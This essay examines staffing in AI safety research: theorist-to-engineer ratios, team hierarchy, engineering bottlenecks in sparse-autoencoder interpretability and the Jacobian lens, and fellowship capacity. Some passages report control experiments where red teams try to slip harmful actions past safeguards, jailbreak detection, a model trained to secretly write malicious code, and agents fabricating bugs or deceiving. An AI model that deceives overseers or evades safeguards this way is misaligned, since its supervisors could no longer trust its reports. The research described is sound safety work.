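The number of engineers needed per theorist is the number of testable ideas a theorist produces in a year multiplied by the engineer-years it takes to test each one. For example, if a theorist produces four ideas a year and each takes 1.5 engineer-years to test, each theorist needs six full-time engineers.

A field of 700 people, the low end of the estimate for technical AI safety, would then need 100 theorists and 600 engineers, who could test 400 ideas a year. The table shows how the best mix changes with the assumptions. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for alignment.

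| Case | Ideas per theorist per year | Engineer-years per idea | Engineers per theorist | Ideas 700 people could test in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 400 |
| Each test takes twice as much engineering | 4 | 3 | 12 | 215 |
| Shared software halves the engineering | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 700 |
| A theorist needs two years for each idea | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 200 |

An idea can be hard to test for two reasons, which have opposite effects on hiring. If everyone knows which experiment to run but it requires a lot of software, the field needs more engineers per theorist, as Andy Jones argued. If nobody knows which experiment would settle the question, as with Alice's problem, a theorist has to work that out first, so she produces fewer testable ideas and the field needs fewer engineers per theorist.

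Having too few theorists reduces the field's output more than having too many. If the field in the starting case had 200 theorists and 500 engineers, it would test 333 ideas a year, 17% fewer than with the best mix, because turning 100 engineers into theorists takes away only a sixth of the engineering. If it had 50 theorists and 650 engineers, it would test only 200, or 50% fewer, because the theorists would supply too few ideas.

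Extra theorists would also let the engineers choose which ideas to test. With 800 ideas and time to test 333, a field with good research taste could pick the more promising ones and might learn more than from testing 400 unselected ideas. The extra ideas would be useless if nobody could tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them.

In practice, however, an experienced Iterator who has finished one experiment can usually think of another without a theorist's help, so a shortage of theorists would probably reduce the number of tests by less than half. These follow-up experiments would tend to extend ideas the field already had.

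According to yams, many of the people interviewed in 2024 wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That is 25 to 50 Iterators per Connector, far more than six. But these hires would join organisations that already had someone setting the direction, and Iterators supply some of their own ideas. For a good interpretability team, yams suggested five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector, and thought they would achieve more than 30 Iterators could alone. This is close to the starting case, but it is one person's judgement.

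The backlog that companies described in 2024 is also ambiguous. A team with too few engineers will have a backlog, but so will any team that writes down ideas, including bad ones, faster than it can test them. The backlog shows that engineering is the bottleneck only if the experiments at the front of the queue are worth doing.

The field doesn't need a ratio of theorists to engineers if each researcher does both jobs. At the rates in the starting case, a person would spend three months finding an idea and 18 months testing it, or 21 months in all. Seven hundred people working this way would test 400 ideas a year, as many as the specialists would.

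Combining the jobs helps if it avoids misunderstandings between the person with the idea and the person who builds the experiment. If this cut the time per test from 18 months to 12, the same 700 people would test 560 ideas a year. But if they were weaker programmers than the specialists and each test took 30 months, they would test only 255. Combining the jobs is more likely to slow down large experiments on commercial models, and to speed up small experiments that one person can write in a few weeks.

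People who can do both jobs also protect an organisation from the effects of bad planning. If ideas run short, some of these people can stop programming and think about what to test next. Under Anthropic's arrangement, as Andy Jones described it, nobody had to predict the correct ratio of theorists to engineers before hiring.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams with the same number of theorists and engineers can work very differently. In one, a single theorist chooses the experiments and six engineers carry them out. In the other, three of the engineers also help design the experiments and explain the results. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) examined whether this difference is related to the kind of science teams produce.

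They began with 89,575 statements by authors in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* about who had done what on their papers. They took the 25 most common activities and grouped those that the same people tended to do. One group consisted of leading activities: conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. The others covered support, such as collecting data, performing experiments, analysing results, commenting and editing.

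Xu and colleagues then calculated each team's *L-ratio*, the share of its authors who did at least some leading work. A team of seven with one leader has an L-ratio of 1/7, or 0.14. If three of its engineers join in the design and interpretation, the ratio rises to 4/7, or 0.57. Xu and colleagues called a team *tall*, or hierarchical, if its ratio was below 0.5, and *flat* if most of its members shared the leading work.

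Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to infer who led and who supported from signs such as career length, first authorship, and how much the paper's topics and references overlapped with an author's earlier work. About 79% of the authors it classified as leaders had leading roles in the statements, and it found about 79% of all the leaders. The correlation between predicted and actual L-ratios was 0.66. They then applied the network to 16.4 million papers published since 1950.

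Flatter teams were more likely to write papers that ranked in the top 10% for how unusually they combined topics, while hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas. Papers from hierarchical teams received more citations in the first ten years, but papers from flatter teams received more after 20 years.

Leaders published more papers in the same year when they worked in a hierarchical team, and supporters published more in a flatter one. A theorist with six assistants may therefore be very productive while the assistants have fewer chances to publish than they would in a flatter team.

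Small teams tend to be flatter, so team size could have explained the pattern. But the pattern remained when Xu and colleagues controlled for team size and compared the same person's work in different teams. In *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) also controlled for whether a project had a grant and the size of the grant, and the pattern still held. They suggested that giving a supporting author a leading role might increase novelty more than changing the team's size.

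Xu and colleagues described the causes as unclear. Scientists may choose flatter teams for their more unusual ideas, as they may with small teams. The measurements may also create part of the association. The network used the overlap between a paper's topics and each author's earlier work, and the novelty score depended on which topics the paper combined. If several authors each bring a different subject, the network may classify more of them as leaders while the novelty score also rises.

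*Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It applied the same definition of leadership to contribution statements from 150,817 papers in *PNAS* and the *PLOS* journals. Outside China, Japan and South Korea, half the papers had an L-ratio above 0.75 and only about a fifth of the teams were hierarchical, which implies an average ratio of more than 0.5. Xu and colleagues had found averages of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 for *PNAS*. The two samples differ somewhat, but such a large gap suggests the result depends on how each group's software interpreted the statements.

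The trends differ too. Xu and colleagues found that the share of hierarchical teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, but Liu and colleagues found that teams became flatter between 2009 and 2016 in all 15 countries they studied. Both could be right, because a long rise can include a short fall. However, Liu and colleagues read the roles from statements, while most of the longer trend depends on roles that a neural network inferred.

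These findings give an alignment team that needs original ideas some reason to let its engineers help choose experiments and interpret results, though a clear leader may be better for developing a good idea quickly. The journals publish mostly biology and medicine, where collecting data can require many people, so the best arrangement for research on neural networks could be different.

### Whether the field has an agreed method

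Andy Jones and Wentworth may both be right about different parts of alignment. The best mix of theorists and engineers depends on whether researchers working on a problem agree on how to test an idea and what would count as success. When they do, a newcomer can choose a sensible next experiment without asking the person who started the research agenda. Engineers can then do a lot of useful work for each theorist, as they could for the physicists looking for the Higgs boson, who already knew how to recognise one.

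In research on control, one group designs safeguards, another tries to make an AI system do something harmful without the safeguards catching it, and both can count how often the attack succeeds. There are many combinations of safeguard and attack to test, so a ratio of six or more engineers per theorist is plausible.

The method for eliciting latent knowledge is less settled. Researchers can check whether a system reports a fact that they already know, but they have no convincing test for facts that only the system knows. Until someone finds one, a small group with slightly more theorists than engineers makes more sense, and the engineers can try out ideas on small models.

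A ratio for the whole field averages over these cases. Suppose 600 of 700 researchers work on problems with an agreed method, with six engineers per theorist, and the other 100 work on problems without one, with 0.75 engineers per theorist. The field would then have about 143 theorists and 557 engineers, or roughly four engineers per theorist. That average is a poor guide to staffing a particular team, because it would give teams in the first group too few engineers and teams in the second too many.

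The mix of theorists and engineers also has to change as a problem develops. If a theorist finds a good test for something nobody could measure before, hiring engineers quickly becomes much more valuable. The field may need more theorists again if years of experiments produce results that nobody can explain, even though there are plenty of experiments left to run.

But an agreed method is not enough to justify hiring hundreds of engineers. Wentworth mainly fears that researchers have agreed on methods for the wrong problems, and Bob would get the same steady results whether or not Wentworth was right. Wentworth proposed asking whether a piece of work will still be relevant once other researchers have solved the rest of the problem, which may involve changes to AI systems that nobody can yet predict. A field with hundreds of engineers should employ at least a few theorists to ask this about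 its most popular agendas, and their jobs should not depend on those agendas.

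## Does engineering capacity hold back interpretability?

Interpretability is a good place to check whether hiring engineers speeds up alignment research. About a fifth of the technical researchers McAleese counted work on it, and even Wentworth thought it might handle the core problems if the field had much more time. AI companies have also come close to testing the question directly, by putting a great deal of engineering into one method, the sparse autoencoder, between 2023 and 2025. Researchers then measured what the method could do.

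### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer changes these numbers, called activations, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's numbers. Researchers can record every activation, but they can't directly read what each one means, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

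A likely explanation is *superposition*. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere.

Suppose a network with two neurons represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activity along the three directions is 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative values gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore only helps a network if few concepts are active at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out.

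That suggests a way to recover the directions. Researchers can look for a large set of them such that a few at a time are enough to rebuild any recorded activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that carries out this search. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, and f is a much longer list giving the strength of each *feature*, the autoencoder's candidate for a concept. The function σ sets weak features to zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the remaining ones. Training adjusts the numbers in W and b to make the following total as small as possible:

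‖x − x̂‖² + α × (number of active features)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes using many features, and researchers choose α to set the strength of this penalty. They don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they have to examine the text on which each feature is active to work out what it might mean. They now often use another language model to do this.

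*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. It broke down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could understand.

### Anthropic's case for more engineers

The following May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger, and found tens of millions of features. A month later, Anthropic argued in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks to progress in interpretability, and ultimately in AI safety. Andy Jones had written something similar about the company's safety work in 2021, but the 2024 article added detailed examples.

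Anthropic expected the claim to surprise people who knew only its early papers, such as a mathematical framework for describing language models and a study of superposition in toy networks, which had needed relatively little engineering. The mathematics of an autoencoder is also simple. Strad, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarized a discussion among the team's researchers and reported that the hard part was running autoencoders too large for one processor, which meant deciding how to divide their parameters among many.

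The post was a recruiting notice, so Anthropic had a reason to stress how much engineers matter. The interpretability team had 18 members, had hired ten people in 2023, and wanted at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would make it 39% larger. These vacancies are better evidence than the post's argument, because Anthropic was willing to pay to fill them. But like the vacancies in MATS's interviews, they show what a team with plenty of its own ideas wanted, which may differ from what the field lacked.

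According to the post, though, the team did not know at first whether autoencoders would work, and it invested in infrastructure only as its experiments succeeded. Since many research ideas fail, it avoided building much for an idea that had not yet shown promise. In Anthropic's account, then, engineering became the bottleneck after an idea had passed its first tests.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

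Anthropic's first example was shuffling data. An autoencoder that receives activations in the order the model processed the text can learn patterns that come only from that order, so the team shuffles the activations first. This is trivial when the data fit in one processor's memory, but by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had 100 billion data points of 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

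Its early solution was quick to write but slow to run. The team split the work among jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and kept only its share of the shuffled result. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, shuffling 100 terabytes requires 1,000 jobs, which together read the dataset 1,000 times. Ten times as much data would need ten times as many jobs, each reading ten times as much, so the total reading would rise a hundredfold. The shuffle took hours at first and days later on.

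In the replacement, which the team adapted from a blog post, each job reads a different part of the dataset, shuffles what it has in memory and distributes it across 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but it can be shuffled separately from the rest, so each pass makes the remaining shuffles a hundred times smaller.

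| Stage | Shuffles still to do | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 terabytes |
| After one pass | 100 | 1 terabyte |
| After two passes | 10,000 | 10 gigabytes |
| After three passes | none | |

A 10-gigabyte shuffle fits in memory, so the third pass is the last. The team now reads the dataset three times instead of 1,000, and a fourth pass would be enough for 100 petabytes. Anthropic wrote that none of this was novel, and that the team stopped thinking about shuffling once it had the new program. An experienced engineer can remove this kind of delay.

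But the perfect shuffle may not have been necessary. At Google DeepMind, Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million. At roughly 14 kilobytes per activation, a bucket takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one machine. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but they had not tested this systematically. If they were right, a small experiment could have shown that some of the engineering was unnecessary.

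Anthropic's other example was its feature-visualisation pipeline, which produces the pages where researchers look up a feature and see text that activates it. The team uses 100 million tokens of text, so every million features create 100 trillion token-feature pairs to check. The team splits both the text and the features into slices. Each job takes one slice of text and one slice of features, then records the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, plus a larger random sample of tokens that activate it. More jobs then combine the results across the whole dataset.

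Researchers also need to see how active the feature is on the surrounding words. Those words are scattered throughout the dataset, and at first each job could not easily read only the parts it needed. The team added a step that goes through the text slice by slice and copies the relevant activations into a separate file for each group of features.

Both programs made research faster, but neither could tell the team whether its features corresponded to the concepts the model actually used.

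### Whether scale answered the safety questions

If a lack of engineering was holding interpretability back, larger autoencoders should have answered safety questions that small ones could not, and outside researchers should have achieved more once the tools were free. When the method fell short, its developers should have been able to trace the failure to poor software or insufficient scale rather than to a mistaken idea about how networks store concepts.

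Researchers did learn something about large models by scaling up. According to Strad's summary, Anthropic's team found parts of a model that responded both to a picture of a dog and to the word "dog", and others that responded to the same concept in several languages. They could not have found the first kind in a one-layer model that processed only text. But finding more features did not help researchers settle what a feature is. When Anthropic moved from a one-layer model to an eight-layer one, it again found interpretable features but had no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found all of them.

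Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also made scaling autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals, along with basic research on how they work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported testing whether autoencoders helped with the practical task of recognising harmful requests, even those containing a *jailbreak*, wording meant to trick the model into complying.

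Smith and colleagues compared autoencoders to a *linear probe*, a much older tool that takes much less compute. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classes the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. They expected the probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought a detector using only a few autoencoder features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

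They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters. All the activations came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with about nine billion parameters.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
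|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single feature | failed to fit even the training examples | worse than the probe |
| About 20 features | nearly perfect | clearly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. The bottom row suggests that the autoencoder lost information when it rebuilt the activations, and that the loss mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced that loss by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, but the simpler method still scored higher.

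The test left autoencoders little room to beat the linear probe, which was almost perfect. A probe also needs labelled examples, which a developer won't have when looking for a problem that nobody has thought of yet. Smith and colleagues found autoencoders helpful for that sort of exploration. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated the two groups of training examples well because only the harmless ones included questions. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the probe as well, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

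Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested detectors on many datasets and under difficult conditions, and those built on autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler ones. Simple methods could also find faults in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several encouraging results for autoencoders that disappeared when the researchers tried harder to find a strong alternative. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

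On the tasks where researchers have carefully compared tools, a large engineering effort did not produce one that clearly beat a tool requiring little work. Most of this evidence concerns detection, though, and autoencoders might do better at explaining why a model behaved strangely.

### What outsiders did with free tools

In 2022, Neel Nanda released TransformerLens, a free library for recording and altering the activations of open models. It saved researchers from writing that code, but anyone who wanted autoencoders for a large model still had to train them. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the cost of training a full set of autoencoders limited research outside industry.

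Their release, Gemma Scope, was meant to remove that obstacle. Its main set contained more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of two open models and selected layers of a third. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) put the amount at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

The team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations because keeping them for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. Training one autoencoder at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built servers that let several training jobs share the same data stream. Few university groups could have paid for this, even if they had the engineers.

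A successor followed in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), it required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first release, and has more than a trillion parameters in total. It also includes *transcoders*, which imitate what part of a layer computes, so researchers can trace how some features give rise to others.

Transcoders that cover many layers need especially large amounts of computation. With a straightforward program, doubling the number of layers quadruples the computation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used software that skips inactive features, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Anthropic released its own code for tracing connections between features in open models in 2025.

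These projects did not need large teams. The technical paper for the first release has ten authors, and the paper for the second has six. Callum McDougall led most of the work on the second, using training code that colleagues had written earlier. As a hypothetical example, if 50 groups would each have spent one engineer-year on their own autoencoders, and a shared set took ten engineer-years to build, sharing would free 40 engineer-years for other research. A shortage of infrastructure can hold back a whole field even when a handful of engineers could fix it.

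The free tools' effect on output is harder to estimate. Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling research on hallucinations, on secret information stored in models and on training safer models. McDougall and colleagues describe a surge of work using autoencoders to study how models work. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 within about five months of its release. An outside researcher can now load a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder with a few lines of code.

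None of this measures what would have happened without the releases. Autoencoders were already popular by 2024, so the number of papers about them would probably have grown anyway. Someone could compare research on the Gemma models with research on similar open models that had no free autoencoders, before and after each release. That comparison still wouldn't separate the effect of Google's engineering from the effect of its computing, because outsiders received the results of both.

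A rise in the number of papers would also not show that the research was useful. Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community had invested too much in autoencoders. Free tools make it easier to test an idea, but they also attract people to the ideas they support. There is good evidence that engineering work and computing costs had kept outsiders from using autoencoders on large models, but much weaker evidence that these obstacles had kept them from answering safety questions.

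### Why autoencoders fell short

Smith and colleagues considered several reasons for their disappointing results. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly with only a few features. Their autoencoders might have learned the right concepts imperfectly or missed some of them. The features might also have represented accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signal.

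They guessed that several of these were true at once. Better training might fix an imperfect or incomplete set of features, but if harmful intent is not made of a few simple concepts, the problem may be more basic. They added that it was extremely hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental ones. They gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other methods, and did not conclude that the main problem was too few engineers or too small an autoencoder.

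Even a fixable fault may need an idea more than infrastructure. For example, some features were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and seemed to have no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues traced them to the penalty in the training formula, which depends only on how often features are active on average. Two features that are each active on 10% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. A penalty on the squares of these frequencies is higher for the second pair (0.19² + 0.01² = 0.036) than for the first (0.10² + 0.10² = 0.020). Adding it largely eliminated the very frequent features, and McDougall and colleagues later used a version of it in Gemma Scope 2.

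Similarly, in *feature absorption*, a general feature stays inactive on some text where it should be active because a more specific feature has taken over part of its role. Matryoshka training arranges features into nested groups and requires the smaller groups to work without the others. It substantially reduced absorption, and Smith and colleagues called it a fairly incremental change to the training objective. Researchers needed engineering to test both changes, but they first had to understand what was going wrong.

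A more serious difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. Lieberum and colleagues said so in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues repeated it almost unchanged in 2025, after a much larger engineering project. Engineers have become good at rebuilding activations accurately from few features, but Kantamneni and colleagues warned that this accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful the features are.

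Lee Sharkey and 28 co-authors reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and concluded that its methods needed both conceptual and practical improvements. Some weaknesses they discuss, such as the cost of applying autoencoders to large models, are clearly problems for engineers. Others concern assumptions built into the method, such as that networks represent concepts as directions. The review supports the view that both kinds of improvement are necessary, but it does not estimate how much progress each would bring, so it does not show which is scarcer.

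### The Jacobian lens

The most striking interpretability result of 2026 so far came from the *Jacobian lens*, a method that doesn't use an autoencoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced the lens, which lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, immediately or later.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. For a layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues work out how a small change in the activations at one token would affect the final layer at that token and every later one. They then average the result over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text:

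J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t are the activations at layer ℓ and token t. Averaging removes effects specific to a particular text and keeps the general tendency. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication, as if every layer encoded information the same way as the last one, and it works poorly in earlier layers.

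When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. They describe the activity the lens picks out as a *global workspace*, a neuroscience term for a limited store of information that many parts of the brain can use. When they suppressed this activity, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

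Some of the experiments were directly about alignment. The lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, even on prompts where the model's visible behaviour was normal. The researchers already knew what was wrong with that model, so this is weaker evidence than finding an unknown fault would be.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the theory to design a new kind of training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only to give reflections based on ethical principles. On 27 test cases where an agent had made up a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. When they removed the activity associated with ethical words, the score rose to 0.22. On 100 role-play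 scenarios, the same training reduced deception from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the activity raised it to 0.23.

The lens avoids both engineering problems in Anthropic's 2024 post. It requires no autoencoder training, so engineers don't have to shuffle terabytes of activations. Each direction already has a word attached, so nobody has to search 100 million tokens for examples that might explain it. The lens needs a lot of computation for each piece of text, but 1,000 pieces are enough, whereas Gemma Scope trained each autoencoder on at least four billion tokens.

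The paper's contribution statement separates the idea from the software more clearly than most such statements do. Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey conceived the lens. Mateusz Piotrowski and Gurnee wrote the first version, and Piotrowski built the software that made the calculation efficient. Adam Pearce and Gurnee built the interactive displays. Two of the other 12 authors, Ben Thompson and David Abrahams, trained autoencoders and transcoders for several of the experiments. So the project began with a new idea, and the team could check it partly because Anthropic already had people and tools for the older method. Gurnee worked on both the concept and the code, which was common on the team according to Anthropic's 2024 post.

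We can't tell from contribution statements which input was scarce, but it helps to ask whether someone could have done the work earlier. The logit lens had existed for years, and other researchers had already averaged Jacobians over a few examples to study how models recall facts. Outsiders could also try the finished method quickly. Gurnee and colleagues published their code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This suggests that the basic method could have been developed earlier if someone had thought of it. The larger findings about reasoning and deception, however, probably depended on access to capable commercial models.

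The lens can't replace autoencoders because it can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. A harmful habit that had become automatic might not show up in those lists at all. Gurnee and colleagues describe other new methods that produce whole sentences about a model's activity, but these take much more compute to train, and their descriptions sometimes include made-up details.

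### Whether the bottleneck alternates

One way to reconcile these results is to say that the bottleneck moves back and forth: engineers are scarce once an idea has worked on a small model, and ideas are scarce once larger experiments have revealed its faults. The advances since 2023 fit this pattern reasonably well:

| Advance | New idea | New infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders on a one-layer model (2023) | A theory of superposition that gave reason to expect the method to work | Storage and shuffling for 100 terabytes |
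| Autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Little; mostly the same method | Faster shuffling, the visualisation pipeline, and training across many processors |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | A separate activity threshold for each feature | 20 pebibytes of storage and shared data servers |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Changes to training that addressed known faults | 110 petabytes of storage and software for multi-layer transcoders |
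| Jacobian lens (2026) | Averaging the effect of internal activity on later words | Modest; efficient calculation and interactive displays |

The biggest difference came from infrastructure in 2024 and from a new idea in 2026, but its source in 2023 is harder to identify. Zeyu Yun and colleagues had already applied a similar method to a language model in 2021, so the basic technique was available two years before it became popular. Better theory, more computing power and more people may all have helped to popularize it.

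Priorities have also shifted quickly within Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which appeared a month after the recruiting post, Chris Olah described "The Next Five Hurdles" for interpretability and began by saying that his answer would have been different a year earlier. A team that hired only for the problems of 2023 would have been poorly prepared for those of 2025, which supports Anthropic's preference for generalist engineers.

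In hindsight, however, almost any field's history looks like an alternation between ideas and tools. The alternating view is useful for hiring only if it can be used to predict which of them will be scarcer. The open questions in the latest work are one guide. Gurnee and colleagues discuss eight limits and unknowns of the lens. Only one, how the workspace varies with a model's size, design and stage of training, mainly requires running the existing method on more models. Most of the rest need new concepts, such as a way to read how the words in a list relate to each other. By this measure, interpretability in late 2026 lacks ideas more than engineering, at least for this method. A shortage of engineers could still hold back other work, such as tracing connections between features in the largest models.

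The order in which a team does its work may matter more than the number of engineers. Smith and colleagues' comparison used activations from one layer and fewer than 9,000 prompts. The activations needed to train an autoencoder for one location in that layer take up about 100 tebibytes, 1/200 of what Gemma Scope stored. A team could therefore have trained a single autoencoder, compared it to a linear probe, and learned about the weakness before covering every layer. Google DeepMind might still have built the full set, since researchers need every layer to trace how features interact, but it would have known more about what the tools could do.

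That comparison also took engineering, because Smith and colleagues had to clean the data, retrain the autoencoders and give the simpler method a fair test. A few engineers who do this early can keep many more from scaling up the wrong method. Anthropic was probably right that it needed more engineers in 2024 to study Claude 3 Sonnet with autoencoders. Its broader claim, that engineering would be a major bottleneck for interpretability, held for applying a promising method to large models but has held much less well for finding a method that answers the safety questions.

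## How fast a field can train and absorb new people

A team like Anthropic's interpretability group can take on several new people if enough of its members have time to supervise them. To have ten times as many researchers, a field needs roughly ten times as many supervisors, and becoming a good supervisor takes years. The field may therefore be unable to reach a target of several thousand people for some time, even if donors pay for every post and plenty of capable people apply.

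MATS interviewed employers and funders in late 2025 and concluded that AI safety organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise the talented juniors entering the field. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality falls. Organisations with money to spend therefore hired very selectively, looking for people who could choose their own research direction and contribute immediately.

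They also relied heavily on personal knowledge, learning more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's praise, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A professor's recommendation counted for little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Good references are therefore scarce too, since they come mostly from the same busy senior researchers. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that anyone in the United States who wants a technical job in AI safety should move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of those researchers work.

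MATS has a stake in the subject because it supplies both training and references. It also found exceptions among large organisations, some of which had enough supervisors to grow but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

### How many capable people the field turns away

In 2023 Hobbhahn guessed that there were twice as many capable applicants as available places if "capable" meant able to contribute within a month of starting, and 20 times as many if it meant able to contribute within six months with decent mentoring. He based this on applications to his own organisation, people he had seen other employers and training programs reject, and conversations with people who were hiring. He said he had no solid methodology and hoped someone would make a proper estimate.

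Nobody seems to have done so for the whole field, but MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives detailed figures for one program's summer 2026 intake:

| Stage | Applicants | Applicants per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 17.5 |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 15.8 |
| Scored high enough for mentors to consider | 804 | 6.4 |
| At least one mentor's group tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 4.1 |
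| At least one mentor's group ranked them | 189 | 1.5 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 1 |

Mentors ranked 1.5 times as many people as the program could take. The true ratio of capable applicants to places was probably higher, because mentors had little reason to rank people they had no room for. If every applicant had been capable, the ratio would have been 17.5, which is still below Hobbhahn's upper figure of 20, though his estimate also covered people who never apply to such programs. The range between 1.5 and 17.5 is hard to narrow because 1,187 people dropped out when a language model scored the applications, before any mentor had judged their work.

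Theory mentors may have had less room for new people than empirical mentors. Mentors ranked 11% of theory applicants and 9% of empirical applicants, but 5% of theory applicants received offers, compared with 6% of empirical applicants. This is weak evidence because many people applied to both tracks.

Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programs accept 1% to 5%. These rates overstate how many people miss out, because one person can apply to several programs. If the same 1,000 people applied to five programs with 20 places each, every program would accept 2% of them, but up to 10% would get a place.

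Training capacity is also growing quickly. MATS has moved to three intakes a year, Anthropic has taken more than 200 research fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI started a five-month fellowship in September 2026. Kairos and Constellation, which run programs for people entering AI safety, count more than 20 research fellowships and expect them to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is at least twice the estimated number of people in technical AI safety, although some fellows work on policy.

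But most of these placements are short. If they all lasted ten weeks, as MATS's autumn program does, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would amount to only 380 to 480 FTEs. Mentoring a fellow for ten weeks is much easier than employing and supervising a new researcher for several years, so the tightest limit is probably how many researchers employers can take on after their fellowships end.

### A model of how supervisors multiply

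Suppose each supervisor trains three people a year, and a third of them become supervisors three years later. Each supervisor then produces one new supervisor a year, after a three-year delay. If M(t) is the number of supervisors in year t and nobody leaves, then

M(t+3) = M(t+2) + M(t)

A field that starts with 100 supervisors and nobody in training will still have 100 after two years. It will have 200 in year three, then 300, 400, 600, 900 and, in year eight, 1,300. If the number of supervisors is multiplied by g every year in the long run, the equation becomes g³ = g² + 1, which gives a g of about 1.47, or growth of 47% a year.

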